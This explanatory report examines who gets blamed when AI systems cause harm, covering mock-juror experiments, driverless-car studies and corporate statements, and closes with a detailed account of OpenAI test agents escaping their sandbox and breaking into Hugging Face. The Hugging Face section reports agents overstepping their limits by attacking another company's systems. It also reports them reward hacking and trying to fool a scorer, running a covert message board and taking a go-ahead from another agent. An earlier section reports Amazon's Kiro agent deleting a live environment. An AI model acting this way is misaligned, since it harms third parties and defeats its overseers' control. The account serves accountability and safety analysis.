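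These differences could cost the victim a lot of money. If each defendant pays only for its own share of a $100,000 loss, the company owes $55,000 according to the first juror, $47,000 according to the second and $30,000 according to the third. The author bears $10,000, $12,000 or $25,000, and loses more if the editor can't pay.

Jurors had blamed the AI in 97 answers. By the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of these (73 per cent). It went to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. The proportional measure cannot be used when the AI had all the blame. By that measure, blame leaked in 26 of 95 answers (27 per cent). Very small changes did not count.

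The higher figure depends on what one thinks the company owes. Employers are generally liable for their employees' faults, and manufacturers are sometimes liable for a defective product even if they were careful. Anyone who thinks AI companies should be treated the same way will say the second juror's answer lets the company escape some of the blame. But American courts usually divide a bankrupt defendant's share among the other parties in proportion to their fault, which is what the second juror did with the AI's share.

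The lower figure is therefore better evidence that people shift extra blame onto users and victims. But it counts only shifts in that direction, and the first juror shows that some people shift extra blame onto the company. The 26 answers are also only about 7 per cent of those analysed, because most jurors never blamed the AI.

Nguyen and colleagues also made it easy for jurors to shift blame to victims and users by writing stories in which these people had made mistakes of their own. The shop owner who lost his files had ignored two emails recommending free backups, and jurors gave him 41 per cent of the fault on average once they could no longer blame the AI. Jurors would probably have shifted less blame to a victim who had done nothing wrong.

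In the third phase, some jurors learned of rules with sharp cut-offs. Under one, a victim with any fault recovers nothing. Under another, a company with at least 51 per cent of the fault can be made to pay the user's share too. Few jurors changed their findings enough to cross a cut-off. Of those who did, some gave no explanation and the rest did not mention the cut-off. One raised the company's share of fault for the leaked manuscript from 10 per cent to exactly 51. This juror's explanation assumed that the company had promised to keep the file safe, but the story included no such promise.

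Nguyen and colleagues propose making careless deployers and users each liable for the full damages the victim can recover. A victim could then collect from the deployer even if jurors had shifted blame to a user with no money. This would not help when jurors shift blame to the victim.

### What people thought about self-driving cars

Experiments on automated driving go back further, and their results conflict. Most of the older ones predate AI agents that can plan and carry out long tasks, so they are useful mainly as history.

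*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) asked people about cars in which a human and a machine shared control. When both made a mistake, participants blamed the machine less than the human. According to Cosmos' *Blaming the driver in a 'driverless' car*, the researchers saw real parallels in a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 and in the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018. They wrote that "we should perhaps be concerned about public underreaction" to such accidents.

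*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed an automated car more than a human driver, whether the situation was harder for machines or for humans. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) found that people generally blamed AI agents about as much as humans or corporations. Oddly, participants blamed an AI less when it caused harm than when it took the same risk and caused none. Stuart and Kneer's favoured explanation is that people want to avoid a responsibility gap, perhaps because someone has to answer for real damage and an AI cannot.

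The findings on cars conflict less than they seem to, because Franklin and colleagues compared a machine driving with a human driving, while the 2018 study looked at a human and a machine sharing the driving in one car. People may hold machines to a higher standard and still expect a human who is present to step in.

A 2022 experiment at Delft University of Technology supports this. Participants mainly blamed the driver for crashes in partially automated cars, even though they recognised that the driver was less able to prevent them, according to TU Delft's AiTech paper on meaningful human control, published in *AI and Ethics*. The experiment's own report, *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, explains that supervising is hard because people's minds wander when they only have to watch, and they need time to work out what is happening before they can take over.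 This is another example of Elish's moral crumple zone, but here ordinary people blamed the driver without any help from a manufacturer.

With full automation, blame moves towards companies and governments. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 people judged crashes between vehicles and pedestrians, and gave the users of fully autonomous vehicles little blame but the manufacturers and government a lot. However, *完全自动驾驶车辆事故的责任归属*, a Chinese-language article on responsibility for fully automated crashes, reports that people in China and South Korea held the occupants of driverless cars more responsible than passengers in ordinary taxis. Participants expected these occupants to have foreseen what might happen if they used such a car, but did not think they had more control than taxi passengers.

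More recent work has not settled the matter. Carro and Lagnado cite *Public trust and blame attribution in human-AI interactions* (Mei, Cannon and colleagues, 2025), which compared driving with air traffic control, as evidence that people blame humans less than automated vehicles. *The Double Standard of Ownership* tested how people divide blame between owners and the property that acts for them, and found that participants never blamed the property more than its owner. The research review in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) concludes that people hold humans less responsible as automation increases, but may still hold them partly responsible when automation is high.

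Many AI agents today are more like partly automated cars than driverless ones, because a person assigns the task and is supposed to check the result. If people judge agents as they judged cars, a company that keeps a human nominally in charge will be able to blame that person, even for mistakes the person could not realistically have caught.

### "That's a people problem"

People also blame users unprompted. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 people who were not AI experts and showed them seven invented chats in which an AI behaved badly. In one it insulted a user who had asked for encouragement, and in another it locked a worker out of leisure activities for 48 hours. Clear majorities thought the AI had behaved badly in four of the chats, and narrow majorities thought so of the insults and of a holiday plan full of invented attractions. In the seventh, the AI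 revealed that it had been using a customer's data for profit, and most people had mixed feelings.

In every chat, though, some participants also found fault with a human. They asked why the user had kept arguing instead of closing the program or switching to another one. One said "the person did not give clear parameters", and Banks noticed that experienced AI users often complained about poor prompts. Others blamed the programmers, reasoning that anything the AI did must have come from them. Earlier in the interviews, 17 of the 28 participants had mentioned humans using AI harmfully, which one called "a people problem".

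Banks analysed the interviews alone, and few conservatives took part, so the numbers are weak evidence about the wider public. But the interviews do show that some customers already believe a bad prompt is the user's fault, so a company would not have to invent that idea.

### "Instructed" or "autonomous"?

Two people could describe the loss of files in Nguyen and colleagues' story differently without lying. The AI was following instructions, because the restaurant owner told it to fix a slow website and it freed up space on a full server. It was also acting autonomously, because nobody told it to delete anything and it decided by itself that the old files did not matter. The experiments suggest how each party might benefit from either description.

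| Party | If the AI was "instructed" | If the AI was "autonomous" |
|---|---|---|
| User | Takes most of the blame | Escapes much of it, especially if the developer was careless |
| Developer | Can call the harm misuse and point to a guilty user | Becomes the main human target, but can call the behaviour unforeseeable |
| Deployer | Can blame whoever wrote the instruction | Can blame the developer's model |
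| Victim | Has an obvious culprit, who may have no money | Has a stronger claim against a company that can pay |

The developer's blame in the bank story was about the same whether Brown ordered the hack or the AI chose it, but the user shared more of the blame when Brown ordered it. This gives the developer an interest in the word "instructed". If a court had divided the damages between the two in proportion to Carro and Lagnado's ratings, the developer would have paid 47 per cent when Brown ordered the hack and 69 per cent when the AI chose it. This is only a rough illustration, since the developer's own mistake also differed between the two versions.

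The label "instructed" also protects the product better, because a company can ban a malicious user without changing the model. A developer might still prefer "autonomous" if it had written the instruction itself, or if it hoped jurors would treat the AI as a separate culprit and then divide the AI's share of the blame among everyone else. Some legislatures have tried to rule out that defence.

None of these experiments tested the two descriptions on the same facts. Carro and Lagnado varied what had happened and told participants that investigators had confirmed it. In a real case, the parties might still dispute what the AI did and why. The participants also answered alone and online, after reading a short story. Nguyen and colleagues recruited only university graduates with experience of online studies, and their jurors never discussed the case. No lawyers questioned witnesses, and participants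 had not been exposed to months of public relations about who was to blame.

In one version of the bank story, the developer that had tested its system too little did offer an excuse. It said that users were expected to supervise the AI continuously, which might have caught the hack in time. Participants still gave the developer 82 for blame and Brown 36. But they had also read that experts said proper testing could have revealed the problem, and a real developer would probably hire its own experts to dispute that.

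## How have companies explained failures of AI products in use?

Like the developer in the bank story, real companies have blamed accidents on the people who were supposed to be watching the AI. They have also blamed customers for breaking the rules and employees for changing a system without permission.

### The person who should have been watching

In December 2016 one of Uber's self-driving test cars ran a red light in San Francisco, and the company blamed "human error". The New York Times later reported that the car had been driving itself. In March 2018 another Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to take over if the software failed, but she was streaming a television show on her phone.

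The NTSB found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and restarted its prediction of her path each time. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. They had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking so that it wouldn't interfere with their own system. The NTSB still gave Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak safety procedures among the contributing factors.

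Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months and sold its self-driving division in 2020. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes a later study that drew 24 sources of risk from the published reports on the crash. It also notes that most AI incidents never get an official investigation of this kind.

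Tesla's dispute began with a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His Model S went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Tesla's lawyers said the plaintiffs were "blaming the car when the driver – from day one – admitted and accepted responsibility", according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million in Autopilot crash*. They had good evidence against the driver, McGee, whose foot was on the accelerator, overriding the car's speed control. The plaintiffs' lawyer replied that the name "Autopilot" misled people about a system that only assisted the driver. A judge's opinion before the trial had mentioned a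 2016 Tesla video that told viewers "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the footage was staged.

In August 2025 Tesla persuaded a federal jury in Miami that the driver, McGee, was mostly to blame. The jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. Tesla still owed about $43 million in compensation, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. The total was about four times the $60 million settlement that the company had turned down, according to Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*.

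Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and its supporters used the jury's division of fault to argue against the punitive damages. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The Chinese news report *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (凤凰网科技, 2026) says the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia argued that such awards discourage useful innovation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also filed a brief for Tesla in July, listed the appeal as pending.

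Other drivers have made similar mistakes. Richards and colleagues found 41 Tesla crashes in a database of AI incidents, several of them into parked emergency vehicles. This weakens the case for blaming one careless man, though without the number of miles driven, the count doesn't show how frequent such crashes are. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars after the US road safety regulator found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. The recall was a software update that added more warnings, and the cars stayed on the road. Tesla later avoided a suspension of its California sales over its marketing of Autopilot, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

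### "User error, not AI error"

Amazon's failure was much smaller, but the company had built the AI, deployed it and employed the user. In mid-December 2025, a cost-tracking tool for customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, went down for 13 hours in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to the system. According to four people familiar with the matter, Kiro determined that it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee said this outage and another were "entirely foreseeable".

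Amazon told the newspaper that this was "user error, not AI error" and that it was a "coincidence" that AI tools were involved. Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts by default, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected. In a public rebuttal, Amazon added that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Gizmodo agreed that a person could have made the error, but pointed out that in this case an AI agent had made it.

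The deletion probably required both the permissions and Kiro's choice. The permissions let the agent delete the system, but they don't explain why it chose to. Amazon responded with staff training and a rule that a second person must review changes to live systems. This was sensible, because a reviewer would catch reckless changes by an engineer as well as by an agent. But the fix doesn't show whether Kiro deletes things more readily than engineers do. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave the newspaper no figures.

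Amazon had a commercial reason to prefer its explanation. It sells Kiro to other businesses, reported strong growth in customers, and wanted 80 per cent of its own developers to use AI for coding every week. Customers would have more reason to worry about an agent that deletes working systems than about a permission that one Amazon team set badly. Amazon wrote an internal report on the outage, but outsiders have mostly had to choose between its public statements and accounts from unnamed employees.

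Some of Amazon's denials were narrower than they sounded. It called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. In March, after reports of outages on its shopping site, Amazon admitted that an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki", but still described the cause as "unrelated to AI". That is hard to accept if the engineer would have acted differently without the advice. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026), a longtime AWS watcher mocked how quickly Amazon published posts correcting the newspaper.

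### A user who broke the rules

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, that August. They said his death was "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

OpenAI replied in November that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). In its filing, OpenAI said that Adam had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts going back several years, and that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also blamed his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the service, according to IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*. OpenAI's terms did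 not allow anyone under 18 to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else", according to Carrier Management (2025).

Defence lawyers usually list every argument they might need, so the labels may mean less than they seemed to in the headlines. "Unforeseeable" is the hardest to defend. According to the parents' complaint, OpenAI's monitoring had flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in Adam's messages. The company also knew that teenagers used ChatGPT, and it did not verify users' ages at the time.

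OpenAI's point about Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts is more serious, but it doesn't rule out the chatbot as a cause. Adam might have lived if he had never been ill, or if ChatGPT had ended the conversations. A court would have to decide whether ending them would have saved him based on the chat logs, and the two sides have quoted very different parts of those logs.

After the parents sued, OpenAI announced new safety measures, including parental controls. In February 2026 it retired GPT-4o, the model Adam had used, from ChatGPT, but said this was because few people still chose it. OpenAI had tried to retire the model in August 2025 but brought it back within days because users complained.

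The Raines' case is now part of a much larger dispute. That same February, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, including one from the father of a 15-year-old in Lebanon, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would shield it from the stricter rules on defective products. Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against the company in October, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

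### An employee who acted alone

Elon Musk's company xAI blamed two failures of its chatbot, Grok, on its own staff. In February 2025 users found that Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot, told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and who, he said, had not yet absorbed xAI's culture.

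In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about other subjects, such as baseball. The company said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, in breach of its policies. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the chatbot around the clock.

The mechanism in xAI's May explanation is plausible. A chatbot that suddenly raises one topic everywhere probably has an instruction about that topic, and Grok stopped once xAI had corrected the prompt. But outsiders could not check whether the change was "unauthorized". Like Union Carbide's alleged saboteur, the employee was unnamed and could not answer the accusation. Even if xAI was right, one person had been able to change what a chatbot told millions of people, three months after a similar episode. By adding a review rule,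 xAI admitted that this was a fault in the organisation.

In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI could not blame a lone employee. Musk first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which partly blamed users. A few days later xAI apologised for the "horrific behavior" and traced it to an update, live for 16 hours, that had revived old instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. The company stressed that the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

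That distinction mattered commercially because, if only the instructions were bad, xAI could delete them and keep the model. It temporarily switched off Grok's text replies, but released a new model, Grok 4, the day after the worst posts. On 14 July, the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. xAI's explanation may well have been correct, but it leaves out why instructions that allowed rudeness led Grok to praise Hitler, when other models given the same instructions might not have.

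### Deployers who pointed at the chatbot, or away from it

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares to travel to his grandmother's funeral. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. When Air Canada refused the refund, he took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

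Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case in February 2024, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission", though Air Canada had not stated it so directly. The airline also argued that the customer, Moffatt, could have found the right policy elsewhere on its website, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The airline said it would comply, and reporters soon noticed that the chatbot was no longer on its website.

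The American insurer UnitedHealth took the opposite line, saying that its algorithm, nH Predict, was only a guide and that human reviewers made every decision about coverage. The algorithm estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, and in 2023 the families of patients who had died sued the company over it. They alleged that the algorithm's estimates had overridden doctors' judgements, that UnitedHealth knew it was wrong 90 per cent of the time, and that the company counted on fewer than 1 per cent of patients appealing. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) summarises the dispute.

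The 90 per cent figure needs caution because it is the share of appealed denials that were overturned, and the few patients who appealed probably had stronger cases than the rest. UnitedHealth's reply is also incomplete, because a person can sign every decision without being free to disagree. The health news site Stat reported in 2023 that managers at the subsidiary that ran nH Predict had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the length it predicted. If that is right, the reviewers were there mainly to approve the algorithm's predictions, and they would have been convenient to blame.

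In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota, John Tunheim, let the families pursue two claims based on UnitedHealth's contracts, which had promised that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. He dismissed the others because federal Medicare law overrides them. The case was still going on in April 2026, and UnitedHealth may have to show how often its reviewers departed from the prediction, which would be much better evidence than either side's summary.

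### How often do companies explain themselves?

These cases are famous partly because somebody sued or leaked information. Richards and colleagues studied a broader set of cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm involving AI. They took all 962 incidents recorded by March 2025, with 4,743 reports, and sorted them by who built the system, who deployed it and who was harmed. They then read everything attached to the 48 incidents that the database's editors had tagged as having a response.

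The editors meant "response" to cover public, official statements by a developer or deployer. They had tagged 163 reports, but only five of these fitted the definition. Three incidents illustrate what such a statement looks like:

- Microsoft published a blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had begun posting racist messages within a day of its release.
- The operator of a security robot that had collided with a toddler in a shopping centre issued a "field incident report".
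- Google acknowledged that its Gemini chatbot had produced inaccurate historical pictures, including racially diverse Nazis.

The companies could hardly deny what had happened. They all promised to improve, but said little about what they had learned or would do differently.

Most of the other tagged reports described what victims, parents or politicians had done. The rest quoted companies answering journalists or regulators, and the companies often blamed the user or a third party. The publisher of Sports Illustrated, accused of running articles by invented authors, said a supplier had assured it that humans wrote them. The developer of a sepsis-prediction algorithm that made far more errors in hospitals than advertised said its customers could tailor it to their needs.

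Companies did not respond more often when it was obvious who was responsible. The same organisation had built and deployed the system in 45 per cent of all incidents, but in only 33 per cent of those with a response. The difference is about six incidents out of 48, so it could be due to chance. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, most of them deepfakes, were over-represented among those with a response because they led to public campaigns. When a large technology company's language model failed in another firm's product, the researchers found no response from the model's developer.

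The numbers don't measure how often companies in general stay silent, because nearly all the reports are in English, a few volunteers submitted many of them, and a company's statement counts only if someone added it to the database and tagged it. But the study suggests that a long public fight like Amazon's is unusual. A company whose AI causes a small harm can often say nothing and wait for people to lose interest.

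### Is it useful to blame the AI?

If companies seldom explain what went wrong, public complaints may be some of the best evidence available. Killoran and Park argue that people who blame an AI are often wrong about who is responsible but right that something has failed. They want investigators to use this blame, which they sort into three types, to help diagnose failures.

| Type of blame | Typical complaint | What may have failed |
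|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | "I don't know how it works" | The designers did not make the system understandable |
| Diminished control | "I couldn't change what it decided" | The organisation handed the AI too much authority |
| Condemnation | "It should never allow that to happen" | The design, training or use of the system crossed a moral or safety limit |

In the UnitedHealth case, for example, families complained that an algorithm had overruled their doctors, which is a complaint about diminished control. An investigator who followed it up would ask how free the reviewers were to disagree with it, and UnitedHealth's defence depends on the answer.

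Killoran and Park made their argument in an opinion article and have not tested whether the types of blame predict what investigators find. The signal also depends on people knowing that an AI was involved. AWS customers could not have blamed Kiro for the December outage, because the public first heard about Kiro's role from employees two months later.

Critics object that blaming an AI makes it a scapegoat and shields the engineers and executives whose decisions shaped it. Killoran and Park agree that an AI cannot be morally responsible, and they warn that "autonomous decision-making" can become an excuse for everyone else. They argue that a complaint about an AI should start an inquiry into the people behind it.

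In the disputes described here, though, companies rarely tried to make the AI a scapegoat. Only Air Canada came close, and it lost its case. Amazon, Tesla and UnitedHealth all played down what their systems had done, and xAI defended its model by blaming the instructions. This is to be expected from companies that want to keep selling or using a product. A handful of well-known cases can't establish a rule, and a company might behave differently if it faced ruinous damages over a model it had already retired. A company might also benefit without saying anything, since some mock jurors who first blamed an AI later moved the AI's share of the fault to the user or the victim.

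## How did explanations of the Hugging Face attack change?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had built the models, set the test and given the agents their instructions, so it could not blame misuse by an outside user. OpenAI's explanation changed over the next five weeks, and outside investigators it had invited disagreed with the company about what the agents were trying to achieve.

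### What the agents did

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, a model has to attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, to prove that it got in. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone on an isolated virtual computer without internet access. But the agents could fetch software through Artifactory, a program made by the company JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own servers.

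The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May | During training, agents begin leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, and some use it to reach the internet. An OpenAI team notices late in the month. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to ExploitGym agents that are using Artifactory as a message board. The staff on call advise that the test need not stop. |
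| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes Artifactory. OpenAI finds that someone has taken control of it, rebuilds it and restarts its hacking tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board. |
| 10–13 July | Agents find login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and break in. They run code on 41 servers and copy four private code repositories. |
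| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack. |
| 19–21 July | An alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems leads the company to the Hugging Face attack, and it admits its part. |

Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder, and had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. On 17 July OpenAI had asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

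### From "hyperfocused" to "warning shot"

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident". It said it had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from doing risky hacking work, because it wanted to measure the most they could do. According to OpenAI, the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

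OpenAI labelled these findings preliminary and admitted that its models needed better alignment. But much of the statement described how capable the models were, and it encouraged security teams to apply for access to them. OpenAI also wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true but incomplete, since Hugging Face had announced the attack three days before OpenAI's alert.

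Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that executives at other AI companies were demanding details and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions the day before. Hugging Face soon published a 23-page report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original statement (Fortune, 2026).

The first of those points, dated 28 July, was that "No models planned for upcoming release were involved in exploiting Hugging Face." A week earlier, OpenAI had referred to a "pre-release model". It now called the same model "an internal-only research prototype" and said it had never intended to release it. This would have reassured customers waiting for the next model, but the wording was narrow. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, had also taken part, though it accounted for only about 5 per cent of the agents involved. In August OpenAI added that a model from the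 same family as Astra, its next release, had regained administrator access to Artifactory on 19 July, but stressed that this was a separate model with different later training. The July sentence remained accurate because it covered only the attack on Hugging Face.

On 26 August the company published two documents. In the first, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it described the models' actions as misaligned and named four patterns behind them:

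- **Reward hacking:** Agents looked for ways to earn a good score without doing the task as intended.
- **Persistence:** They rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible.
- **Unauthorised communication:** They shared discoveries through channels that OpenAI had not approved.
- **Borrowed goals:** They took on aims from one another. One agent hesitated because its task did not cover attacks on real systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

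OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and called it a "warning shot", although a warning shot is meant to miss and this attack hit Hugging Face. One of the outside investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, also called it "a major warning shot".

OpenAI softened an important admission in its second document, the technical report. In the blog post, it conceded that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report it wrote only that they "could have" done so. With that change, OpenAI no longer admitted that somebody had failed to do their job, only that another outcome had been possible. In the technical report, it also described the incident as an "outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events", which is close to calling it a freak event.

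### Stealing the answers or fooling the scorer?

The outside investigators came from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), was also dated 26 August. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board. The agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

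The investigators also found a different main motive for the attack on Hugging Face, which was to learn how an automated scorer worked so that the agents could trick it. The agents had little need to steal answers, because within hours of meeting on the message board they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the flags they already had.

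The numbers behind this finding are rough. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 per cent of them, and finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts for about 30 per cent. Most agents mentioned both, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully. The stronger evidence for the finding is that the agents could already produce the flags.

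OpenAI partly accepted this view in August. It still called the search for solutions online a primary driver of the attack, but acknowledged that many agents had continued because of what they believed about the scorer.

The difference affects what needs fixing. If a model steals answers, the test's owner can respond by securing them better, but that wouldn't fix a model that breaks into another company to find out how to disguise its cheating.

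"Hyperfocused" is also a poor description of much of what the agents did. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the group. After others urged it to end its run, one agent that still had a large budget for its task reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational". Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. A few refused to take part, but the investigators found none that tried to alert a human.

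### Which causes were necessary?

The two August reports and OpenAI's blog post contain evidence for at least five but-for causes.

| Cause | Evidence | Whom it implicates |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded cheating | An agent broke into a hidden program it was supposed to recreate, copied it and earned a reward | OpenAI, as developer |
| Tasks no model had solved | These were 198 of the 898 tasks, but 93 per cent of those discussed on the message board | ExploitGym's makers, and OpenAI for using the test |
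| Safeguards switched off | In later experiments, OpenAI's normal product set-up cut attacks on infrastructure by a factor of up to 100 or more | OpenAI, as operator of the test |
| Flaws in outside software | Agents exploited unknown flaws in Artifactory and in Hugging Face's systems | JFrog and Hugging Face |
| Warnings not acted on | Staff saw the message board in late May and again on 27 June | OpenAI's managers and security staff |

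OpenAI reviewed records of a training run that contributed to the main model and found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more common as training went on. Some of these attempts earned rewards. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website didn't let it set the time. The agent took control of the underlying computer, changed the time and got its reward. OpenAI concluded only that such rewards may have contributed to the later attack. That is fair, because OpenAI has not published an experiment that removes those rewards.

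OpenAI had also trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents. The company believes the unauthorised messages resulted from this teamwork training. Customers want both qualities, so OpenAI cannot simply remove them.

The unsolved tasks clearly mattered, since they made up 93 per cent of the tasks on the message board and would have made up only about 22 per cent if difficulty had made no difference. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs are impossible to attack in the intended way. But people will often give AI agents impossible tasks by accident, and an agent ought to be able to report that it is stuck. The impossible tasks are a better explanation of when the agents started to cheat than of why they were willing to break into another company.

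OpenAI had a good reason to switch off its filters, because a model that refuses to hack can't show how well it hacks. That reason does not justify the missing monitoring, since alerting staff need not limit what a model can do. OpenAI already had a system that read models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before they act, and alerted staff to trouble. It ran this system on much of its other work but not on these tests. OpenAI estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, though that monitoring may have benefited from hindsight.

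The hundredfold reduction came from OpenAI's standard instructions and the software around the model. Dividing the 700 attackers by 100 would have left about seven, but the real number could have been quite different because the agents recruited one another.

Flaws in outside software are the least convincing explanation. OpenAI closed one hole in Artifactory on 5 and 6 July, and agents had found another by 8 July. If JFrog had fixed any single flaw in advance, the agents might well have found a different one. The first message board didn't require a flaw, because OpenAI had given the agents a shared login that let them write to Artifactory.

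The ignored warnings are the most damaging to OpenAI as an organisation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* focused on them. By 27 June, staff had linked the suspicious activity to ExploitGym agents and their message board. Yet according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the crash a week later did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. This resembles the delay at Babcock and Wilcox, where an engineer's warning did not reach other plants until after the Three Mile Island accident.

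The employees who let the test continue could easily have become a moral crumple zone. OpenAI did not name them or single them out for blame. It promised clearer rules about when to report a problem and who may stop a test, which suggests that the old rules contributed to the incident.

A badly written instruction is another possible cause, but the evidence for it is weak. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not published the exact prompt, but the outside investigators reported that the instructions clearly told agents to use only the specified flaw.

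### How independent was the investigation?

Two METR employees and one from Redwood did the work. OpenAI first invited them to its offices for two days, then asked them back twice, for six days in total. They spoke with nine researchers and received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

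OpenAI limited the examination to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions. OpenAI asked for one of these, whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

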